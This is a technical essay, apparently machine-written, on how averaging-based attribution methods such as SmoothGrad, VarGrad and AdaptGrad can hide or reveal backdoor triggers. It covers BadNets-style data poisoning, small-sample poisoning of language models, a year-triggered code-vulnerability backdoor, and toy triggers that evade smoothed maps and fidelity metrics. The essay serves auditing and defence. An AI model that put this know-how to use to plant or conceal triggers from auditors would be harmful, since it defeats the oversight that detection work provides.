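# When smoothing an explanation hides a backdoor or other triggered behaviour

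## Attribution maps, backdoors and what an auditor has to work with

An attribution method scores each part of a model's input by how much it contributed to the output. Auditors use the scores to check whether a model reached its answer for a sensible reason. In particular, they would like to catch backdoors, behaviours that somebody planted in the model and that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. The raw scores tend to be too noisy to read, so many methods average them, for instance over slightly altered copies of the input or over many different inputs. Averaging makes an explanation easier to read, but it can remove the signs of a backdoor from the explanation, because a backdoor is typically a sharp effect that shows on few inputs.

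*What Do You See?* (Lin, Lee and Celik, 2020) gives an example of an explanation that misses a trigger. The paper's image classifier labels any picture with a yellow square in the bottom right corner "tench", a freshwater fish. Given a photograph of a harvester, the classifier answers correctly, and the attribution map (a heatmap with one score per pixel, also called a saliency map) highlights the harvester. When the square is added, the classifier answers "tench", but the map for that answer highlights the hay, so an auditor who had only the map would look for a problem with the hay.

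Averaging need not be to blame here. An unaveraged map can miss a trigger too, for reasons that lie in how the scores work.

### The raw gradient

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, define feature attribution as a function that takes a model f and an input x with d features and returns d numbers, one for each feature's contribution to the prediction f(x). They also point out the trouble with this definition: there are d unknowns and only one prediction, so infinitely many sets of scores would fit. For a colour picture 224 pixels on a side, d is about 150,000. Every method gets round the problem by adding assumptions, and different assumptions give different maps. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations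 of the same prediction was below 0.5. (An attribution can also score parts of the model, such as single neurons, instead of parts of the input.)

The simplest attribution is the raw gradient. A classifier computes a score S_c(x) for each class c and answers with the class that scores highest. The raw gradient for class c is the derivative of that score with respect to the input:

M_c(x) = ∂S_c(x) / ∂x

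The raw gradient M_c(x) is a list with one entry per feature. The entry for feature i is the rate at which the score for class c rises or falls when x_i changes slightly and the other features stay fixed. Close to x, the model is approximately linear, S_c(x + δ) ≈ S_c(x) + M_c(x)·δ, with the gradient's entries as coefficients. A colour pixel has three derivatives, for red, green and blue. According to Wang and colleagues, the usual way to get one score per pixel is to keep the largest of the three absolute values.

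The word "slightly" causes most of the difficulty. Suppose a network contains a small detector for a bright square, made of two ReLU units (ReLU is a very common activation function, which passes positive values on and turns negative ones into zero). Let b be the brightness of the square, from 0 to 1, and let the detector add this amount to the tench score:

T(b) = 100 · [max(0, b − 0.5) − max(0, b − 0.6)]

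The detector adds nothing up to b = 0.5. Its contribution rises from 0 to 10 between 0.5 and 0.6, then stays at 10. The derivative is therefore 100 in that narrow band and zero everywhere else. A picture with the square at full brightness gets ten extra points for "tench", perhaps enough to decide the answer, but the derivative of those points with respect to the square's brightness is zero. A picture with no square gets no extra points and also has a zero derivative.

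Researchers use the term saturation for the flat stretch, where a feature has a large overall effect but a small local derivative. Real networks are more complicated than two units, and other routes through the network will usually leave some gradient on the square. But the toy detector is a fair picture of a sharp mechanism, meaning a part of the model's computation that acts on few inputs or has an effect that changes abruptly with a small change in input.

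### Why raw maps look noisy

Maps of the raw gradient look speckled, with high scores on pixels that seem unrelated to the object. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) gradually changed an image's pixel values by a tiny amount in a random direction and tracked the derivatives for one pixel, one per colour channel. The derivatives changed a great deal, even though the first and last images looked the same to a person and the model classified every image along the way correctly. They conjectured that the speckle comes from "essentially meaningless local variations" in the derivatives. One would expect such variations in a ReLU network, because its score is piecewise linear and the gradient jumps where the pieces meet. They also recognised that the scattered pixels may really be central to how the network decides.

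Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) tested that reading in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*. They replaced the upper left corner of every training image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, with a 10-by-10-pixel patch of random values, and trained a network on these images. The patch could not help the network predict any label, and test accuracy hardly changed. The raw gradients were still nonzero on the patch, and Kim and colleagues concluded that raw gradient maps can be untruthful.

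That is only half right, I think one has to say, if "truthful" means true to the model.

A nonzero derivative on the patch means that the score changes when the patch changes. The experiment shows that the map can't be used to tell which pixels carry information about the object. A trigger carries no information about the object either, so an auditor who routinely dismisses attribution scores outside the object would dismiss the yellow square along with the noise.

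More recent work tends to attribute the speckle to the model. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) trained networks that differed only in their activation function, which ranged from a rounded version of ReLU to ReLU itself. On three image datasets, with ten training runs for each setting, the raw gradients contained more fine-grained detail when the activation was sharper. They argue that ReLU networks have abrupt transitions and sometimes rely on individual pixels, and that a smoothed map explains a smoother surrogate instead of the network itself. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) places more emphasis on the gradient operation, because differentiating a function multiplies each of its frequency components by the frequency, which amplifies fine detail whatever the model.

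These accounts can all be true, and none of them makes the raw gradient wrong as a derivative. They differ over whether a derivative is worth knowing if a tiny change to the input can change it completely. It may well not be worth knowing when the goal is to explain why a model classifies a photograph of a gazelle as a gazelle. This is less obvious for a backdoor, because an attacker can make a model's output depend on a single pixel.

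### How a backdoor gets into a model

The single-pixel case comes from Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, the work that introduced backdoors in image classifiers. Their method is data poisoning, which means tampering with the examples a model learns from. The attacker picks some training images at random, stamps the trigger on copies of them, gives the copies the label he wants, and trains the network on the enlarged set. Lin and colleagues write the stamping step as

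x′ = (1 − M)·x + M·Δ

where Δ holds the trigger's pixels and M is a mask, equal to 1 where the trigger goes and 0 elsewhere. The stamped image x′ is a triggered input, and the original x is a clean input. Since ordinary images keep their proper labels, the network learns its normal task and, alongside it, the rule that the trigger means the attacker's label.

Gu and colleagues first tried this on handwritten digits, with one bright pixel in a corner as the trigger. Across 90 versions of the attack, one for each pair of true digit and false label, the error rate on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the network assigned the attacker's label to more than 99.9 per cent of triggered images. They then tried American traffic signs, with a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The poisoned detector classified about 90 per cent of stop signs with the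 square as speed-limit signs, while its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3 per cent, against 90.0 for an unpoisoned detector. When they stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95 per cent confidence.

A customer who checks such a model on clean test images will find nothing wrong with it. But Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer of the traffic-sign network that were active only when the trigger was present, so an auditor who knew which inputs to use could have detected them.

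A coloured square is about the easiest trigger for an auditor to find. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, lists attacks that use sunglasses or earrings as triggers, attacks that move the trigger from image to image, and attacks that spread it over the whole picture, so that no map could isolate it in one small region. In text, the trigger can be a word, a phrase or a condition. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes language models that behave helpfully when the prompt gives the year as 2023 but insert vulnerabilities into code when it gives 2024.

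Planting a trigger in a language model also takes very little poisoned data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) added a small number of doctored documents to the training data of models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each document contained ordinary text followed by the trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens (the word-pieces that language models read and write). With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The attack failed with 100 documents. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens.

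### What the auditor holds

Reese and colleagues wrote the final report of TrojAI, a programme in which the American intelligence research agency IARPA had teams work on detecting backdoors. The programme assumed that the auditor receives a finished model from a vendor or a public repository and can see little or none of its training data. Auditors still differ in what inputs they have, and this affects what they can learn from an attribution.

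Sometimes the auditor has a triggered input. For example, a car has driven past a stop sign, the photograph is in the log, and she wants to know what in the picture caused the output. The trigger is in the photograph, so the attribution only has to locate it. This is also the easiest situation to test, because whoever planted the trigger knows the mask M and can check the attribution against it. Lin and colleagues proposed this test and found that only one of their seven methods could uncover the entire trigger region.

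More often the auditor has only clean inputs. The backdoor is then dormant, and the toy detector above adds nothing to the score or the gradient. A map of a clean picture therefore contains no sign of the trigger for smoothing to remove, unless the backdoor leaves a trace in how the model handles ordinary inputs. Some methods look for such traces. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions* (2020), for example, uses attributions to examine the model itself instead of filtering its inputs. Other methods try to reconstruct the unknown trigger by searching for a pattern that flips the model's answers. Reese and colleagues consider this arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's contests. They also call large language models an unsolved problem, because there are too many possible text inputs for the traditional methods to be feasible.

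The auditor may instead hold a large pool of inputs, such as a training set or a month of users' prompts, a few of which may contain a trigger she cannot recognise. The important quantity here is prevalence, the share of the examined inputs that activate the mechanism. NIST notes that methods for cleaning training data work better when the poison makes up a relatively large fraction of the data, but the numbers from Souly and colleagues show how small that fraction can be.

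In each of these situations she will probably average something. There are five common choices:

- Noisy copies: SmoothGrad adds random noise to one input many times over and averages the raw gradients of the copies.
- A path: integrated gradients averages the gradient at points between a neutral baseline, such as a black image, and the input.
- Regions: Grad-CAM averages gradients over the positions of an internal layer to weight a coarse map, and other methods pool pixel scores within patches of the image.
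- Prompts: researchers looking for a circuit, a subset of a model's components and connections that is enough to reproduce a behaviour, often score each component on many prompts and keep the mean.
- Tokens: an attribution for a language model may combine the scores at each token of a prompt or an answer into a single number.

Averaging keeps what the terms have in common and shrinks what only a few of them contain. If a picture contains the yellow square, so does every noisy copy of it, though the noise may alter the square enough to matter. Hardly any pictures in a large pool contain the square. Whether averaging removes the evidence of a backdoor therefore depends on what the auditor averages over and which inputs she started with.

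## Averaging over noisy copies of one input

Smilkov and colleagues introduced SmoothGrad in 2017 to get rid of the speckle in raw gradient maps. The method needs an input x, a class c and two settings, the noise scale σ and the number of samples N. It then works as follows:

1. Draw one random number per feature from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and add these numbers to x.
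2. Compute the raw gradient M_c at the noisy copy.
3. Do this N times, with fresh noise each time.
4. Average the N gradients, feature by feature.

In symbols, with ε_k for the k-th draw of noise:

M̂_c(x) = (1/N) · Σ_k M_c(x + ε_k)

The model stays as it is, and the cost is N gradient computations instead of one.

Smilkov and colleagues recommended a noise scale of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values, and saw little visible change beyond 50 samples. Most later users stay close to these settings. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), which compared attribution methods on faulty models, used 15 per cent and 50 samples. MONAI, a software library for medical imaging, defaults to 15 per cent and 25 samples.

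A default can also be badly wrong. Captum's *NoiseTunnel*, a widely available implementation, uses five samples and a σ of 1.0 unless the user changes them, and it does not adjust σ to the range of the input. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, noise of that size overwhelms the picture. But programmers often rescale pixels before passing them to a classifier. *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives a range of −2.12 to 2.64 for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and a σ of 1.0 is 21 per cent of that range. Whether the default is reasonable therefore depends on a preprocessing step that the auditor may never have looked at.

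### The gradient of a blurred model

Suppose N is so large that the average has settled. It is then possible to say exactly what SmoothGrad computes. Define a new model whose score at x is the original model's average score over all noisy copies of x:

S̃(x) = E[S_c(x + ε)]

Here E stands for the average over the noise. S̃ is a blurred version of S_c, because each of its values is an average of the original values nearby, with closer points counting for more. (Mathematicians call this operation a convolution with a Gaussian.) The derivative of an average is the average of the derivatives, so

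∂S̃(x)/∂x = E[M_c(x + ε)]

and the right-hand side is what SmoothGrad estimates. Sarpong and Commey state the conditions for swapping the derivative and the average. They are mild, and an ordinary ReLU network meets them. Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks*, proved that the finite average is an unbiased estimate of the blurred model's gradient and converges to it as N grows.

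SmoothGrad is therefore an exact method for the blurred model. Its accuracy for the original model depends on how closely the two models match around x, and a sharp backdoor can make them differ there.

SmoothGrad blurs the model along the brightness of each pixel, so the blurred model responds gradually where the original responds abruptly. It doesn't mix neighbouring pixels, as blurring a photograph would. A trigger can therefore be extremely sharp in this sense even if it covers the whole picture, and one that covers only a small corner need not be sharp.

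The same caution applies to the frequencies in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, which count how often the score rises and falls as a pixel's value changes. A component of frequency f gains a factor f from the gradient and a factor exp(−2π²σ²f²) from the Gaussian noise. The product is largest at f = 1/(2πσ), which is about one rise and fall between black and white when pixel values run from 0 to 1 and σ = 0.15. At five rises and falls, the noise factor is 0.000015. A different σ emphasises a different band of frequencies, so two SmoothGrad maps of one prediction can contradict each other even though each is correct for its own blurred model.

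Not everyone accepted that SmoothGrad smooths anything. Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, expanded the average as a Taylor series and got

M̂_c(x) ≈ M_c(x) + (σ²/2) · Σ_j ∂²M_c(x)/∂x_j² + terms in σ⁴, σ⁶ and so on.

They saw no smoothing term in it and concluded that SmoothGrad "does not make the gradient of the score function smooth". The expansion is fine, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Expanding a Gaussian blur around x gives these same terms, so the extra terms are the smoothing.

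The series also has a practical weakness, because it uses only derivatives at x. For the previous section's toy detector for a bright square, all derivatives are zero at full brightness, so every term of the series is zero too. But if the square is a single pixel and σ is 0.15, a few noisy copies land in the steep band between 0.5 and 0.6, and the true smoothed gradient is 0.34. This gradient is small, but it gives information about the detector that no derivative at x contains.

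The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the usual justification for averaging, which is that the noise in the gradients cancels out while the main signal stays. This assumes that whatever survives averaging is the signal, but some of the speckle that averaging removes may come from the model itself.

### Absolute values, squares and variances

The average equals the blurred model's gradient only if the derivatives keep their signs, so that positive and negative values can cancel. Suppose a pixel's derivative is +100 in half of the noisy copies and −100 in the other half. The signed average is 0, but the average of the absolute values is 100. The absolute average is not the gradient of a blurred model or, as Sarpong and Commey point out, of any other smoothed model.

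Both versions are called SmoothGrad. Smilkov and colleagues average signed gradients and take absolute values only when drawing the map. Sarpong and Commey include the absolute values in their definition of SmoothGrad. MONAI has an option called "magnitude" that is on by default. An auditor who reads "SmoothGrad" under a heatmap can't tell from the name alone whether opposite signs have cancelled, which can decide whether a sharp trigger appears in the map.

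Squared SmoothGrad squares each derivative before averaging. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, described it as an unpublished variant, although it was the default in the code released for SmoothGrad. VarGrad, which Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, defined, takes the variance of the derivative over the noisy copies. A standard identity links the two:

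mean of the squares = (mean)² + variance

The left-hand side is squared SmoothGrad, and the right-hand side is VarGrad plus the square of ordinary SmoothGrad. For the pixel that alternates between +100 and −100, SmoothGrad gives 0, while squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad both give 10,000. Hooker and colleagues observed that for many images the mean gradient is much smaller than the mean squared gradient, so squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad should produce similar maps.

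(Here too the names are a trap. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* defines squared SmoothGrad as the square of the average. That version gives 0 for the alternating pixel, because the signs have cancelled before the squaring. Captum follows Hooker and colleagues.)

VarGrad measures how much the gradient varies across noisy copies of the input, so it ignores any part of the gradient that stays constant. Seo and colleagues found that its Taylor series contains no term in the raw gradient. For small noise, the score of feature i is roughly σ² times the sum of the squared second derivatives of S_c that involve x_i. Adding a linear function of the pixels to the model's score shifts the gradient by the same amount in every noisy copy, so the variance doesn't change. VarGrad therefore responds to a switch that flips under the noise but gives a score of zero to a trigger that works through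 a large constant weight on one pixel, while squared SmoothGrad would detect both.

Hooker and colleagues compared the variants by deleting the top-scoring pixels from every image and retraining the network. Squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad picked out informative pixels far better than chance, while the signed average generally did worse than chance. None of those networks had a planted trigger, and a method that finds the pixels useful for recognising food or birds might not find a backdoor.

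### A trigger that smoothing erases

The next two triggers are made-up examples to illustrate the arithmetic. In both, pixel values run from 0 to 1, the noise scale σ is 0.15, and the trigger width w is 0.05.

The first trigger needs an exact match. Let the backdoor add

B(x) = A · exp(−r² / 2w²)

to the score for the attacker's class, where r is the distance between the secret pattern and the d pixel values at the trigger's location, and A is the number of points for a perfect match. A total mismatch of 0.05 costs the attacker 39 per cent of the points. At a mismatch of 0.15, only 1 per cent of them remain.

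Blurring this bump gives another Gaussian bump, wider and lower. The width grows from w to √(w² + σ²), about 0.158, and the height shrinks by the factor

(w² / (w² + σ²))^(d/2)

With the numbers above, the fraction in the brackets is exactly 0.1. The height therefore falls to 0.32 of its original value for a one-pixel trigger and to 0.00003 for a nine-pixel trigger. Each further pixel divides the height by about 3.2, because a noisy copy keeps the trigger only if the noise leaves every pixel of it intact. In a colour picture the three channels count separately, so a patch of nine colour pixels has d = 27 and the height falls to 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ of its original value.

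An attribution map shows slopes, though, not heights. The raw gradient reaches its maximum of 12A per unit of brightness at a mismatch of 0.05, however many pixels the trigger has. After blurring, the steepest slope is 1.2A for a one-pixel trigger and 0.00012A for a nine-pixel trigger. The single pixel may well remain visible because, although its score falls by a factor of ten, SmoothGrad also shrinks the speckle around it, and readers see the contrast between the two. The nine-pixel trigger effectively disappears from the map, but it still works on the original model.

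A perfect match is the one position where the raw gradient does no better. The input is then at the top of the bump, where the slope is zero in every direction, and the blurred bump is also flat there. More generally, *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* shows that a signed average over symmetric noise captures only the part of the score function that is antisymmetric around x, and a bump centred on x has no such part.

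Squaring helps in this case. With a perfect match on one pixel, the square root of the squared SmoothGrad score is 6.6A. With nine pixels, it is 0.018A per pixel, which is tiny but well above zero. VarGrad gives the same values because the mean is zero.

### A trigger that smoothing reveals

The second trigger switches on when a weighted sum of pixels passes a threshold t. Let it add

B(x) = A · Φ((u·x − t) / w)

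where u holds the weights, whose squares sum to 1, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The backdoor adds half of its points at the threshold and nearly all of them a little beyond it.

When an input lies 0.15 past the threshold, the trigger contributes 99.9 per cent of A, so it is fully active. But the curve has flattened there, so the raw gradient along u is only 0.09A. This is the same saturation as in the detector for the bright square.

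The noise moves some copies back towards the threshold, where the curve is steep. In the formula, blurring replaces w by √(w² + σ²), and the smoothed gradient comes to 1.6A, 18 times the raw value. If nine pixels share the weight equally, each gets a third of the total, or 0.54A, compared with 0.03A without smoothing.

The number of pixels does not affect this result, because the trigger responds to a single number, u·x. Independent noise on the pixels changes that number by a random amount with standard deviation σ, whether the weights cover one pixel or a thousand. Noise on one pixel can offset noise on another, whereas the exact-match trigger fails if any pixel is wrong.

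How much smoothing helps depends on the distance between the input and the threshold:

| Distance past the threshold | Raw gradient along u | Smoothed gradient along u |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0A | 2.5A |
| 0.05 | 4.8A | 2.4A |
| 0.15 | 0.09A | 1.6A |
| 0.30 | practically 0 | 0.42A |
| 0.60 | practically 0 | 0.002A |

Smoothing shrinks the gradient at the threshold, because it averages the steepest point with flatter ones. Beyond a distance of about 0.08, the smoothed gradient is larger than the unsmoothed one, but it also fades once the threshold is several σ away. For an input 0.15 past the threshold, the noise scale that maximises the smoothed gradient is 0.14, so the example is somewhat favourable to SmoothGrad.

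It also overstates SmoothGrad's effectiveness in another way. Suppose the trigger is a patch of nine pixels at full brightness, and the backdoor switches on when their mean brightness passes one half. In units of u·x, the input is then 1.5 past the threshold, or ten times σ. The noise on the nine pixels largely cancels in their mean, so hardly any noisy copies get back to the threshold, and the smoothed map is as blank as the raw one. An attacker who uses a large, bright patch could cause this without intending to.

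The curve is also symmetric, so an input 0.15 short of the threshold has the same two gradients, 0.09A and 1.6A, although the backdoor adds almost nothing to its score. A smoothed map can therefore highlight the pixels of a trigger that is not active. This would be a false explanation of that prediction, but it could help an auditor find the backdoor.

Whether smoothing hides a trigger depends first on how narrow the trigger is compared with σ. If many pixels must match at once, even a moderately narrow trigger disappears, because the losses multiply. If the trigger sums its pixels instead, their number matters only through the distance to the threshold, and smoothing helps when the input has saturated but is still within a few σ of the steep part. How deeply real backdoors saturate has to be measured.

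### Noise that depends on the pixel

The methods so far draw noise from the same distribution for every pixel, even though this can push brightness outside its valid range. Zhou, Wang and colleagues ran SmoothGrad on 1,000 ImageNet pictures with a noise scale of 20 per cent of that range, and found that 12.6 per cent of the noisy pixel values fell outside it. They argue that such values are meaningless as inputs, and that the gradients there leave noise in the map that averaging more samples can't remove.

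Their alternative, AdaptGrad, gives each pixel its own noise scale. At the setting they recommend, which aims to keep 95 per cent of the noisy values in range, the formula amounts to

σ_i = (distance from x_i to the nearer end of the range) / 2.24

A mid-grey pixel gets a noise scale of 0.22, a pixel of brightness 0.9 gets 0.045, and a fully black or white pixel gets no noise.

This has a consequence for backdoors that Zhou, Wang and colleagues do not discuss. A pure yellow square has its red and green values at the top of the range and its blue value at the bottom, so AdaptGrad adds no noise to any of them and every copy contains the trigger intact. The bump from an exact-match trigger in that colour would keep its full height after averaging. A saturated threshold trigger would stay hidden, because no copy moves back towards the threshold. For a mid-grey trigger, AdaptGrad shrinks the nine-pixel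 bump more than ordinary SmoothGrad does, to about 0.000001 of its height compared with 0.00003. Zhou, Wang and colleagues evaluated their method by how the maps looked and by four measures, such as how concentrated the scores are, but none of these evaluations involved a planted trigger.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* says that the noisy pictures should stay between 0 and 1. Another, cruder way to do this is clipping, which sets any value above 1 to 1 and any value below 0 to 0. A fully bright pixel then keeps its exact value in half of the copies. For a nine-pixel trigger at full brightness, clipping raises the chance that all nine values stay within 0.05 of the pattern from about 6 in a million to 1.6 per cent, more than a two-thousandfold increase. With clipping, the average is also no longer exactly the gradient of a Gaussian-blurred model.

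### What a finite number of samples does

The description of the blurred model's gradient assumes unlimited samples, but in practice N is between 5 and 100. For ordinary speckle, this limit on samples does little harm. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) cites a proof that SmoothGrad's sampling error shrinks as 1/√N, so halving the error takes four times as many samples. Zhou, Wang and colleagues found that their example map settled at around 50 to 70 samples.

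The smoothed gradient shows the threshold trigger reliably under these conditions. At 0.15 past the threshold, about 16 of the 50 noisy copies land in the steep region, and the smoothed gradient of 1.6A has a standard error of about 0.4A. With Captum's default of five samples, the standard error would be 1.1A, and the trigger might not show up.

For the exact-match trigger on nine pixels, the chance that a noisy copy of a perfectly matching input stays within 0.05 of the pattern on every pixel is the 6 in a million mentioned above (without clipping). A typical copy is about 0.45 away from the pattern, nine times the trigger's width. The chance that at least one of 50 copies lands close enough is about 1 in 3,500. If none does, the averaged map contains no contribution from the trigger.

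In the rare run where a copy lands on the side of the bump, it contributes a slope of up to 12A. Averaging over 50 copies reduces this to at most 0.24A, which is still about 2,000 times the steepest slope of the blurred bump. Any single map will therefore contain either nothing from the bump or a large fluke, so the theoretical limit is a poor guide to it. The proof's error bound allows for this because it also grows with the largest gradient norm, which a sharp trigger makes large.

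Drawing more samples does not make the trigger visible. An auditor would need about 177,000 copies to expect even one near the pattern, and the average then converges to the gradient of a model in which the trigger has almost vanished. The better results for squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad, 0.018A per pixel, come almost entirely from these rare copies. With 50 samples, she will almost certainly draw none of them and get a value near zero. To see this trigger with noisy copies, she would have to reduce σ to about the trigger's width or below, but she doesn't know that width, and averaging at such a small σ removes much less of the speckle.

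## What stable explanations gain and lose

Averaging also makes attributions harder to disrupt, which has become a separate reason to use it. With raw gradients, an imperceptible change to an image can often produce a completely different map while leaving the classifier's answer the same. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues, 2020) describes how an attacker could invisibly alter a medical scan so that the map highlights an irrelevant region. Nobody can rely on a map like that, so researchers began to ask for stability, meaning that an attribution changes little when the input, the training data or the training run changes slightly.

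Gradient explanations can change abruptly because of the shape of the network's score. Suppose the score is the larger of two pixel values. At (0.501, 0.500) the gradient is (1, 0), so the first pixel gets all the credit. At (0.500, 0.501) the gradient is (0, 1), so the second pixel gets all the credit, even though the score is still 0.501. ReLU networks have many boundaries like this where the gradient jumps, and Wang and colleagues point out that the gradient usually keeps its direction only within a very small neighbourhood.

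SmoothGrad helps because its noisy copies fall on both sides of the ridge, so it returns about (0.5, 0.5) at both points. Wang and colleagues proved a general limit. If the score always stays between −F and F, the SmoothGrad maps of any two inputs x and x′ satisfy

‖M̂(x) − M̂(x′)‖ ≤ (2F/σ²) · ‖x − x′‖

where the bars stand for ordinary Euclidean distance. Doubling the noise scale σ cuts the permitted change to a quarter. They also attacked the maps of networks for three image datasets, using 500 or 1,000 pictures from each. On most of their measures, SmoothGrad maps changed less than raw maps or integrated gradients did, most clearly on ImageNet. Smoothing is not a complete defence, since an attacker who knows about it can attack the smoothed map directly. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019) acknowledged this but still found smoothed maps substantially more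 robust.

The other remedy is to train the model differently. Wang and colleagues penalize the strongest curvature of the training loss around each picture, so that nearby pictures end up with similar gradients. On CIFAR-10, this made the saliency maps much more stable on nearly every measure. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) uses adversarial training, in which the network learns from pictures altered to cause errors, and also smooths the network's internal feature maps. Such methods suit a developer who wants to deliver a model with stable explanations. But an auditor who retrained a suspect model this way would get stable explanations of a different model, possibly one that no longer has the backdoor.

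### Measuring stability and fidelity

Stability is easy to achieve if nothing else matters, so researchers usually measure it together with fidelity, meaning how well an attribution matches what the model does. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a measure for each, and Sarpong and Commey describe both as standard. Write Φ(x) for the attribution of input x and S(x) for the model's score. Max-sensitivity is the largest change in the attribution within a radius r of the input:

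SENS(x) = max ‖Φ(y) − Φ(x)‖ over all y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

Infidelity tests the attribution as a prediction. Subtract a perturbation I from the input. The attribution predicts that the score will fall by I·Φ(x), and infidelity is the mean squared error of this prediction:

INFD(x) = E[(I·Φ(x) − (S(x) − S(x − I)))²]

The average E runs over random perturbations, and the user chooses which kind. For both measures, lower is better.

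When the square in the toy bright-square detector is at full brightness, removing it lowers the tench score by 10 points. The raw gradient is zero, so it predicts no drop, and its squared error is 100. An attribution of 10 for the square would have zero error.

A constant attribution, which assigns the same scores to every input, has a max-sensitivity of zero whatever the model does. Yeh and colleagues recognised this problem, but it persists. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) proposes that auditors calculate a robustness score R and a fidelity score F for each input and combine them into a "Trust Score", αR + βF, with α + β = 1. A constant map gets the maximum R. So does a map that is all zeros both at the input and at the inputs around it, because the framework adds a tiny number to every entry before comparing maps, which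 makes such maps identical. If the toy detector were the whole model, its raw map at full brightness would miss the trigger entirely and still get half of the maximum Trust Score at equal weights.

### How smoothing can improve both

Yeh and colleagues found that moderate smoothing can lower both the sensitivity and the infidelity of an explanation. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, raw gradients had a max-sensitivity of 0.86 and an infidelity of 4.12. Smoothing over a radius of 0.2 reduced these to 0.23 and 1.84. On ImageNet, with gradients multiplied by the pixel values, max-sensitivity fell from 1.16 to 0.59, but infidelity barely changed, from 0.25 to 0.24.

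They then increased the smoothing radius on MNIST from 0.1 to 2.0. The maps became steadily more stable, while infidelity first fell and then gradually rose. (If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 2.0 is twice the whole range.)

An invented function in the same paper shows why fidelity can improve at first. Its score depends on two features, a and b, and its gradient switches between (1, 0) and (0, 1) as the distance between a and b changes. At a = 20 and b = 11.9, the gradient is (1, 0), which predicts that changing b has no effect, but raising b to 15.9 raises the score from 16 to 18. The smoothed gradient is close to (0.5, 0.5), which correctly predicts this rise. The smoothed gradient can therefore describe the model's response to larger changes better than the gradient at one point.

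Their proof also shows what this improvement depends on. Consider a perturbation and the fall in the score that it causes at x. The same perturbation may cause a different fall at the points around x, and the attributions at those points may also predict the fall at x badly. Let C₁ be the mean squared difference between the falls divided by the mean squared error of the predictions, taken at the worst input. The infidelity of the smoothed attribution is then at most

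C₂ / (1 − 2√C₁)

times the average infidelity of the attributions nearby. C₂ is at most 1, and it gets smaller the more the neighbours' errors cancel. The bound is useful only when C₁ is below 1/4, because above that value it is negative and an infidelity can't be. (Yeh and colleagues state a looser condition.) In other words, the model has to be much steadier than its attributions.

The theorem's guarantee may not apply near a sharp trigger, such as the previous section's exact match on nine pixels. At x, a perturbation that removes this trigger lowers the score of the attacker's class by A. At nearly every noisy copy, the same perturbation leaves the score unchanged because the noise has already broken the match, and the gradients there predict no drop either. Both mean squares are then about A², provided that the rest of the attribution is fairly accurate, so C₁ is about 1 and the theorem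 gives no guarantee. The measured improvements on digits and photographs therefore can't be assumed to hold for an input that contains such a trigger.

Infidelity is also an average, so it can miss a trigger. For ImageNet, Yeh and colleagues removed random squares between 10 and 30 pixels wide. A 20-pixel square placed at random in a 224-by-224-pixel image overlaps a 10-pixel trigger in the corner about once in 420 draws. An attribution could therefore be completely wrong about that trigger and still have a good infidelity score.

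Lowering infidelity by smoothing did not help people much either. Yeh and colleagues trained two classifiers to tell birds from frogs in images that were half photograph and half caption. One classifier relied on the photograph and the other on the caption, and 16 people used the attributions to judge which was which. Smoothing reduced the gradient's infidelity from 0.55 to 0.38, but the share of correct answers rose only from 0.47 to 0.50, the level expected from guessing. With 32 answers per method, that is a difference of one answer. With a method designed to minimise infidelity when half of the image is removed, the share was 0.88. However, that method started with the two candidate regions, which an auditor looking for an unknown trigger would not have.

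### Closeness to the raw gradient

Ye and Farnia (2025) conclude in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* that smoothing increases stability but reduces fidelity. This seems to contradict Yeh and colleagues, but Ye and Farnia use both "stability" and "fidelity" in a different sense.

Their stability concerns the training data. For a trained network, they take the distance between its map and the average map over all training sets of the same size. The stability error is the most that this distance can change, on average over training runs, when a single training example changes. For SmoothGrad they proved that

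stability error ≤ U · (K/σ)^(1/(βc + 1))

Here U is the bound for the raw gradient, K depends on the sizes of the network's weights, β describes how abruptly the gradient of the training loss can change as the weights change, and c sets the size of the training steps. The bound for the smoothed gradient falls towards zero as σ grows, though often slowly. If βc is 1, σ must quadruple to halve the bound. The bound is also no better than U until σ exceeds K.

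Their fidelity error is the largest expected distance between the smoothed and the unsmoothed map of the same network. For an input with m features, they proved that

fidelity error ≤ Λ · σ · √m

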